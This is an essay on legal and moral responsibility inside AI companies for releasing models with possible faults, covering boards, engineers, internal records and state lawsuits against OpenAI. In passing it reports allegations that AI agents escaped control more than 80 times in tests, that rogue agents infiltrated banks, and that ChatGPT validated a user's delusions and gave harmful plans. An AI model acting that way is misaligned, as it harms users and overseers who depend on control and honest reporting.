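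If the signs and the 10% estimate did reach the board, the directors would have to respond in good faith. They should ask how staff arrived at the figure, what the study would cost and whether the launch can wait, and they should record their reasons. If they still chose to release the model, they would probably not be liable under Delaware law, even though the company would be negligent under Hand's test. Delaware judges don't correct honest business decisions, but they distinguish between taking a business risk and allowing the company to break the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so directors who let the company skip a study they knew its framework required would knowingly be letting it break the law.

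A board also depends on what managers tell it. Florida's complaint alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, and that when they asked for proof, they learned that some of the features had not been approved. Much of this part of the complaint comes from a magazine article, and Altman has described himself in court as "an honest and trustworthy business person". If the account is accurate, the directors were right to ask for proof. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman for not being candid with them, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A board may therefore have much less power over a chief executive in practice than it has in law.

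A Delaware court extended the duty to executives in the 2023 *McDonald's* decision. An executive's duty usually covers only their own department, and they must report serious problems upwards. A head of safety who received both warning signs and deliberately kept them from the chief executive could therefore be liable to the company.

### Researchers and engineers

An employee who carelessly injures someone is legally liable, but victims seldom sue engineers, because the company is much richer. In California, an employer must usually cover an employee's losses from doing his job or obeying instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. For most technical staff, what they owe other people is therefore more a moral question than a legal one.

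An employee with partial knowledge can be blameless for not acting on it but still be to blame for keeping it to himself. Suppose an engineer has seen only the first warning sign and puts the chance of a fault at 2.3%. He has no good reason to demand a $20 million study, but he should still tell somebody. If there is even a 1% chance that a colleague has seen the second sign, his message might lead the company to do a study worth $60 million more than it costs. The message takes a few minutes to write and is worth about $600,000 on average.

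Following instructions is a weak excuse for someone who knows that what he is doing is wrong. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped to develop software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. In 2017, an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. An engineer whose boss tells him to skip a safety test usually has a better excuse, because his boss may have seen other results or know that another team has already done the test. He loses this excuse if he knows something important that his boss doesn't and says nothing.

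It is harder to say how much more an employee must do once he has warned his managers of a danger. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. One of the engineers, Bob Ebeling, blamed himself for thirty years. It is hard to see why anyone else should have blamed him, since he and his colleagues had made their case to the people who could stop the launch.

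An engineer who loses such an argument can resign. This ends his own contribution, and a public explanation may warn outsiders, but resigning quietly does little for the public. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". However, if all the worried staff leave a company, nobody inside is left to object. Resigning seems obligatory only when an engineer has already tried to stop a release he believes is unjustifiable, and staying would mean helping with it.

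How much we can expect of staff also depends on what they risk by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but many dangerous releases are lawful. SB 53 fills part of this gap by forbidding large developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and normally share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter.

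This protection covers only staff whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If the security team has seen one warning sign and customer support has seen a second, the support worker probably isn't covered. The protection also doesn't extend to dangers that harm users one at a time. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws protect people who choose to report, but none of them requires an ordinary engineer to do so.

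### How managers come to know too little

Warnings from engineers can also fail to reach the board. Nelson (2019), in *Disclosure-Driven Crime*, uses Volkswagen to explain how. Senior executives demand results without asking how their subordinates will achieve them. Employees who might object are afraid to, and the executives can later deny all knowledge. Nelson thinks this lets middle managers organise wrongdoing on a large scale while the people above them stay wilfully blind.

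The same pressure that, in Nelson's account, leaves executives knowing too little and middle managers too much can also keep a middle manager ignorant. If the chief executive asks him only whether the model will be ready on time, he may ask his engineers only whether anything will stop the launch. An engineer who puts the risk at 2.3% truthfully says no. The manager then has nothing to hide, because he never asked about the danger.

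Ordinary summarising has a similar effect. If a warning has to pass through three managers and each passes on 70% of such warnings, only about 34% reach the top. Each manager may be making a reasonable judgement about what their boss has time to read. The presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had first recommended against it. Senior executives can reduce the problem by asking to see the worst result as well as the summary.

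### Does blaming the company excuse its people?

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Solving it by blaming only the company assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame the company takes reduces its members' share.

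If the victims lost $1 billion, every dollar the company pays in compensation reduces what others owe, but the company's blame does not reduce anyone else's. If two people push a stranger's car into a canal, and neither could have moved it alone, each is to blame for sinking it, and neither is only half as bad as someone strong enough to do it by himself. In the same way, a release manager who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk is no less reckless because his company also had a bad reporting system.

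Other people's involvement reduces someone's blame only if it gives him a good reason to act differently. A reviewer may reasonably rely on a specialist to check something he doesn't understand, but the fact that others will check the same thing is not a good reason to check it less carefully. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of faults misses 20%. If three reviewers each rely on the others and catch only 40%, together they miss about 22% (0.6³), assuming their mistakes are independent. The public is then slightly worse off than with one careful reviewer, even though each of the three can say that two other people approved the model.

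Blaming the company can even add to what its members must answer for. If a bad procedure caused the harm, everyone with the power to change it has a duty to do so, including people who joined after the harm occurred. A new chief executive who knows about the procedure and leaves it in place will be to blame for the next release, though not for last year's.

The opposite danger is that everyone blames one convenient person. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators agreed that her inattention was the main cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers. The car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Days before the crash, an Uber manager had warned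 executives by email about the programme's safety. Prosecutors decided that Uber had committed no crime, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Vasquez was at fault, and other people's failings didn't excuse her. She became a scapegoat because no one else was prosecuted. An AI company could also create a scapegoat by dismissing only the engineer who signed the last test report.

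### Responsibility among four people

Suppose the company in the worked example made its decision as follows. A safety engineer connected the two warning signs and wrote a memo estimating the chance of a fault at 10% and recommending the study. The release manager accepted the figure but told the chief executive only that there were "minor open issues". The chief executive, who had told everyone that the launch date would not move, approved the release without asking what the issues were. The chair of the board had never put safety on the agenda.

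| Role | What the person knew | What the person could have changed | What the position required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Both signs and the 10% estimate | Could warn others, but not stop the release | To report the danger clearly |
| Release manager | The same | Could pass on the memo or refuse to recommend release | To give the chief executive an accurate account |
| Chief executive | That some issues remained | Could pay for the study or delay the launch | To ask about open issues, and to make it safe for staff to answer |
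| Chair of the board | Nothing about this model | Could have required regular safety reports | To make sure serious dangers reached the board |

The release manager seems most to blame. He understood the risk, had no good reason to accept it, and could easily have passed the memo on. By hiding the figure, he also kept the only person who could pay for the study from considering it. He was reckless, and fear of the chief executive is only a partial excuse.

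How much the chief executive is to blame depends on why he didn't ask. If he believed the danger was "minor", he was careless, and his attitude to the launch date helps to explain why his manager played it down. If he suspected the danger was serious and preferred not to hear about it, he is about as much to blame as the manager, and perhaps more, because he had more power and more to gain.

The chair is more to blame for years of neglect than for this release. Shareholders could argue that she made no attempt to oversee the company's most important risk, but they would have to show that she knew she was failing in her duty. The victims would find it much harder to sue her because she knew nothing about the model.

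The engineer did what his job required. He could have sent the memo to the chief executive himself, but he had no reason to think the manager would misrepresent it. If he found out before the launch that the chief executive had never seen the 10% figure, and still said nothing, he would deserve some of the blame too.

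## Proof: what a developer's records show, and what the law rewards

If the victims of that release sued, their lawyers would look for the engineer's memo. Neither the memo nor the release manager's message about "minor open issues" would prove much about him alone, since he might never have read the memo and might have believed the message. But if he had replied to the memo and accepted its 10% figure, the three documents together would be strong evidence that he understood the danger and hid it. Courts usually have to infer states of mind this way because people seldom admit that they were reckless.

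### What records can prove

| Record | What it can help to prove | What the company might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Its readers knew about the danger | The result was ambiguous or concerned an earlier version |
| Test plan | Staff overlooked a danger that an expert would have tested for | Nobody in the industry tested for it at the time |
| Warning from staff or users | The people who received it had reason to look further | It was vague, or one of thousands |
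| Launch record | Testing stopped because of a deadline | Staff had already learned what they needed to know |
| Public claim that contradicts a private finding | Somebody understood the finding and wanted to hide it | The people who made the claim had never seen the finding |

Whether such records are enough depends on what has to be proved and to what standard. Suppose the manager never replied to the memo, and jurors think it 70% likely that he read it before the release. Whether he read it hardly matters for an ordinary negligence claim, because a reasonable manager would have. If the plaintiffs have to prove that he was aware of the risk, 70% meets the usual civil standard. It probably doesn't meet the "clear and convincing" standard for punitive damages in California, and it would not support a criminal conviction.

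Two cases about the Ford Pinto illustrate the difference a company's internal records can make. In *Grimshaw*, a California case about a Pinto that caught fire, the jury learned about Ford's crash tests and awarded punitive damages. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in another Pinto in 1978. The judge kept most of Ford's internal documents out of that trial, largely because they concerned other model years, and in 1980 the jury acquitted the company.

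A company that has made such records usually has to hand them over. Civil plaintiffs can demand relevant documents once a case is under way, and prosecutors can subpoena them. The constitutional right not to incriminate oneself protects only people, so an American company can't use it to withhold its files. If a company destroys emails to keep them from a court, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable, but a company faces no such penalty for never having written a report.

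### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier.

According to the state's notice, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police. They asked for the date of every change. They also asked for the company's public statements about the shooting, and its organisation charts and staff lists for three dates,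 the last being the day of the shooting. OpenAI had until 1 May to respond (FOX 13 News, *Florida launches criminal investigation*, 2026).

These documents could show whether OpenAI had a rule about reporting threats, who was in charge of it, and whether staff changed it after it failed. But the published list doesn't mention test results, staff warnings or records of release decisions, which would be better evidence of what anyone knew about the danger.

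Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. The mental element is the difficult part. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the key question is whether the developer intended to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Knowing that some users will commit crimes can't be enough to make a developer responsible, because a company that publishes maps knows the same about its customers.

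Florida's civil suit of 1 June avoids some of this difficulty. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but it doesn't have to show how much testing would have been enough. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These penalties apply only to wilful violations, but under the statute a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so carelessness can be enough.

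Florida's complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances to parents with studies in which researchers posed as teenagers. In one study, ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. These findings help show whether the assurances were true. The complaint is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew, because much of it relies on published studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits. For example, the state infers from "widespread reporting" that OpenAI knew children under 13 used ChatGPT. The reporting makes it likely that somebody at OpenAI knew, but an internal estimate of the number of young users would be much better proof.

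The state's request of 28 September for a temporary injunction depends less on anyone's state of mind, because it concerns what OpenAI may do next. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the state wants independent guardrails for new models and a court order to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language. The state cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. It also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

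By late November, news outlets had reported no criminal charges and no ruling on the injunction. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. It also says it will work with Florida and other states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times.

### Other states, and the verdict against Meta

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, without good grounds, that its products were safe. The states cite warnings from whistleblowers, insufficient testing between releases, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share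 of computing power to safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

The whistleblowers' warnings could be the most valuable of these, if they described specific dangers and reached the people who approved releases. The pledge is easier to check, because OpenAI should have records of how it used its computers. But breaking a promise about research doesn't show that anyone thought a particular model was dangerous. The eight cases and Florida's are pending.

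In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026). The gap could be evidence of concealment, or it could be a difference in counting, if OpenAI published only the serious incidents and gave the state every minor one as well. Knowing why OpenAI's staff left incidents out would help a court decide. OpenAI, which objects that California is singling it out, published a new framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*.

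Arizona has also opened a criminal investigation. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced on 18 November that her office was looking into the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" at OpenAI and other companies she would not name. She has not published details of what the agents did, and the investigation may not lead to charges. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, NDTV's source.

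A New Mexico jury found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, civilly liable for harm to children on its platforms. The verdict suggests what a successful case might look like. According to Mondaq, there was evidence that Meta knew about specific, ongoing harms, was repeatedly warned about particular failures in its safety systems, kept the designs that contributed to the harm, and misled the public about safety. New Mexico and Florida have since rejected an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims against Meta, Hindustan Times reports. Meta declined to comment to the newspaper.

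The states suing OpenAI want to prove the same pattern, but a jury has to connect each warning with the product that caused the harm. Meta ran much the same platforms for years while the warnings accumulated. OpenAI replaces its models every few months, so it can argue that a warning about one model is weak evidence about the next. This argument fails if staff knowingly carried the same weakness over from model to model. The Meta jury also applied the civil standard of proof, which would not be enough for a conviction if Florida's criminal investigation led to charges.

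### When a user commits the violence

Even perfect records of what a developer knew don't prove that the developer caused a murder. In the suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, how his handgun worked. He could have found both answers elsewhere. If he would have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, its answers were not a factual cause of the deaths, no matter how carelessly OpenAI designed it.

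The plaintiffs might do better to argue that OpenAI should have noticed the pattern in the user's questions. He had allegedly asked how many victims would bring notoriety and, less than a day before the attack, what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. A person who read these questions together would have been alarmed. But the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI could have recognised the danger in time, and that cutting off his access or calling the police would probably have prevented the attack. Answers to the subpoena's questions about cooperation with the police could provide evidence on this point.

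Courts sometimes help plaintiffs who can't prove what a warning would have achieved. Ramakrishnan describes the "heeding presumption", under which a court assumes that an injured person would have followed an adequate warning. This seems fair in a case like Sam Nelson's. He allegedly asked ChatGPT about combining two drugs, and it never suggested that the combination could kill him. The presumption doesn't help when a user already means to kill someone, because a warning would not deter him.

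Cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions fall in between. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg he wasn't crazy to suspect his mother of poisoning him, and he later killed her and himself. If this is true, ChatGPT may have strengthened his reason for killing her, which ordinary factual information would not do. The conversations could show whether his suspicions grew as ChatGPT agreed with him. They could also show that he was already dangerous, and it may be impossible to know what he would have done without ChatGPT.

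Internal records can help a claimant indirectly with causation, since civil courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Criminal courts do not relax it for prosecutors.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company can use its tests as evidence of care, as OpenAI does in *Raine*. But the same tests may help plaintiffs prove that the product can cause their injury and that the company knew this, which exposes the company to punitive damages.

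Makers of many dangerous products have the same incentive. Ramakrishnan worries more about it in AI because regulators often give other manufacturers a reason to test, and he sees no comparable system for AI development. The public also depends on AI developers to discover the dangers, since they employ most of the experts and control the technology.

Strict liability would not solve the problem. It makes evidence of carelessness less important, but plaintiffs would still need to prove causation, and any evidence of causation would cost the company more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between offering a model through its own service and letting anyone download it. If a criminal uses the service, the developer's logs may identify the model he used. If he downloads the model, his victims may never learn which one it was. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous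 form of release. Strict liability would also remove a reason against that choice, which is the risk under negligence law that a jury might find it unreasonable.

California's allegation about the 80 incidents illustrates the effect on disclosure. If the allegation is accurate, the state drew one of its most damaging comparisons from what OpenAI had candidly told officials. A company could avoid such a gap by publishing every incident or by recording fewer of them.

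A report that identifies a fault in a model poses little legal risk to a company that acts on it. If the company repairs the fault before release, there are no victims to use the report in court. The risk is greater if the company might release the model anyway, or if the same fault has already hurt people.

### The Pinto memo and the mock jurors

Companies that analyse a risk and then accept it have particular reason to worry about juries. Many people believe Ford calculated that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to repair the car. The belief comes from an analysis that Ford sent to regulators in 1973. Ford estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. It estimated that this would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, which it valued at $49.5 million, counting each death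 as $200,000.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The analysis concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not rear-end collisions, and it covered American cars and light trucks in general. The value per death came from regulators. The judge in *Grimshaw* did not let the jury see the analysis, so it can't explain the verdict. But companies still learned from the story that a written comparison of lives and money could ruin their reputation.

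The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors respond to such comparisons in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a car maker whose faulty electrical design caused fires that killed four people a year. Correcting it would have cost $16 million a year, or $4 million for each life saved. In one version, the company had not analysed the costs and benefits. In others, it had done so and decided against the change, valuing each life at either $800,000, the compensation courts had awarded, or $3 million, a figure regulators used.

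Participants tended to impose higher punitive damages on companies that had done the analysis. Using the higher value of life, which means taking the victims' interests more seriously, did not protect a company. This is worrying because Hand's test for negligence requires much the same comparison. If jurors punish companies for making that comparison, companies have a reason to decide by instinct or leave their reasoning out of the files.

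Participants in the experiment may have punished companies for knowing about the risk, as the law of recklessness requires, rather than for analysing it. The company that did no analysis had thought the risk insignificant, while the others knew how many people would die. Participants also read a short summary and, unlike real jurors, did not deliberate. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that included a book co-written by Viscusi, because Exxon, the defendant in the case, had funded some of the research.

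The result is also less relevant to the worked example than it appears. Viscusi's companies accepted the risk because they calculated that the precaution cost more than it was worth. In the worked example, an honest analysis would show that the company should do the study.

### Would the company now do the study?

The company may have a financial reason not to look for the fault. Suppose, as in the discussion of directors, that it expects to pay for only a fifth of any harm it does, and that it could repair the fault cheaply if it found it. Suppose also that if the new model has the fault, an older model already in use has it too. A report of the fault would then let the older model's victims win $300 million in claims they could not otherwise prove.

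The study has an 8% chance of finding the fault, so it would save the company $16 million on average (8% × $200 million). But it would cost $20 million and add an average of $24 million in claims from the older model's victims (8% × $300 million), leaving the company $28 million worse off on average. A clean result might help the company defend itself if the fault appeared later, but this is worth at most $4 million. To the public, the study is still worth $60 million more than it costs, and the extra $24 million would go to people the company had injured.

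More generally, if the company expects to pay a share s of the harm, the study pays for itself when

80s > 20 + 24

with the figures in millions of dollars. That means a share above 55%. If the report created no extra claims, 25% would be enough. A remedy can therefore work by making the company pay more of the harm, by making the report less costly to it, or by penalising it for not looking.

The rule on willful ignorance treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge, to stop people from benefiting by not looking. It probably wouldn't apply to a 10% chance of a fault, but suppose a court lowered the threshold and awarded punitive damages whenever a company had deliberately avoided a study. The company would pay them only if the fault existed, so the award would have to be about $280 million to outweigh the $28 million the company would lose by doing the study. If the victims had only an even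 chance of proving that the avoidance was deliberate, the award would have to be about $560 million. These amounts are 1.4 and 2.8 times the $200 million of compensation and may exceed the constitutional limit on punitive damages, so the company would probably still skip the study.

This remedy also gives managers a reason to avoid becoming suspicious. The company has two warning signs only because somebody noticed and recorded them. If suspicion carries heavier legal consequences, the company could collect fewer complaints and ask its staff fewer questions. The rule works best when a cheap test is available and the records clearly show that somebody refused to run it.

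**The malfunction rule.** Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction by a model should be enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, without expert evidence about how the developer had tested the model. Courts already apply similar rules to defective products and to accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. He suggests two possible definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties.

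One reason for the malfunction rule is that plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert willing to testify. Many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on those developers for access to models. Under the rule, a case could go ahead without an expert. The jury could still decide for the developer, so a good study would help the defence.

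If the rule raised the company's expected share of the harm from a fifth to a half, the study would save it $40 million. Suppose also that the older model's victims could now win half of their $300 million without the report. The report would then add only $12 million to what the company owed them. The company would gain $8 million by doing the study, so it would do it.

This depends on the fault being visible. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself has plainly malfunctioned, but one that accurately explains how a handgun works has not. The rule also doesn't help victims of a cyberattack who can't tell which model the attacker used. The company would probably still skip the study for faults that can't be traced to its model.

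The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

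The presumption about disclosure applies against a company that hides its study, but not against one that never did a study and so has nothing to disclose. The other presumptions help more, because they let victims win without internal records. A report showing that the company knew of the risk also harms it less when fault is irrelevant and the directive itself provides only compensation. The company could ordinarily escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that defence would fail here because the study could have found it.

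If the older model came out before December 2026, its victims could not use the directive, and the report would still add $24 million to their claims. The company would then do the study if the directive raised the share of the harm it expected to pay for above 55%. That is plausible if the fault injures people or destroys their private property, but very unlikely if it cripples a bank, because the directive compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover property used exclusively for business.

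**Protecting good-faith tests.** Many American states keep hospitals' reviews of their own mistakes out of malpractice trials, so that doctors will discuss them frankly. A legislature could protect a developer's safety tests in the same way. In the worked example, this would remove the $24 million of extra claims, but the study would still cost the company $4 million more than it saved. Protection combined with the malfunction rule would make the study worth $20 million to the company.

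This protection would deprive the older model's victims of evidence of what had injured them. A company could also commission a protected study, learn that its model was dangerous and release the model anyway. The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only reports that the company promptly gave to a regulator, and if the company lost it by ignoring the findings. Developers can already get some secrecy by having lawyers order tests in preparation for a lawsuit, but this doesn't protect the underlying facts, and it encourages staff to treat safety as a legal problem.

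Outsiders who test models in good faith need a different kind of protection. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. This wouldn't lead a developer to do its own study, but outside researchers might find the fault, so the developer could no longer keep the public from learning about it simply by not looking.

**Compulsory outside evaluation.** Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to investigate or failing to hire competent independent evaluators. Officers and directors could have to pay compensation themselves after a catastrophe. In the worked example, a penalty on the company would again have to reach about $280 million. This approach has an advantage over the rule on willful ignorance because nobody would have to prove what the managers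 suspected.

He doubts that such penalties are enough. They come only after somebody has been hurt, and they have little effect on a company that already faces ruin. Such a company may even take greater risks, since a successful new model might save it. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that those investigations are done properly before anyone is harmed.

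Under such a law, the company would do the study if the evaluator knew about the two warning signs and could insist on it. An evaluator who didn't know about them might run a general evaluation, testing the model for biological weapons and hacking risks, and miss the fault. The company would still have a financial reason not to find the fault, so it might withhold the warning signs or choose an undemanding evaluator. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluator, who would need access to complaints and staff reports as well as to the model.
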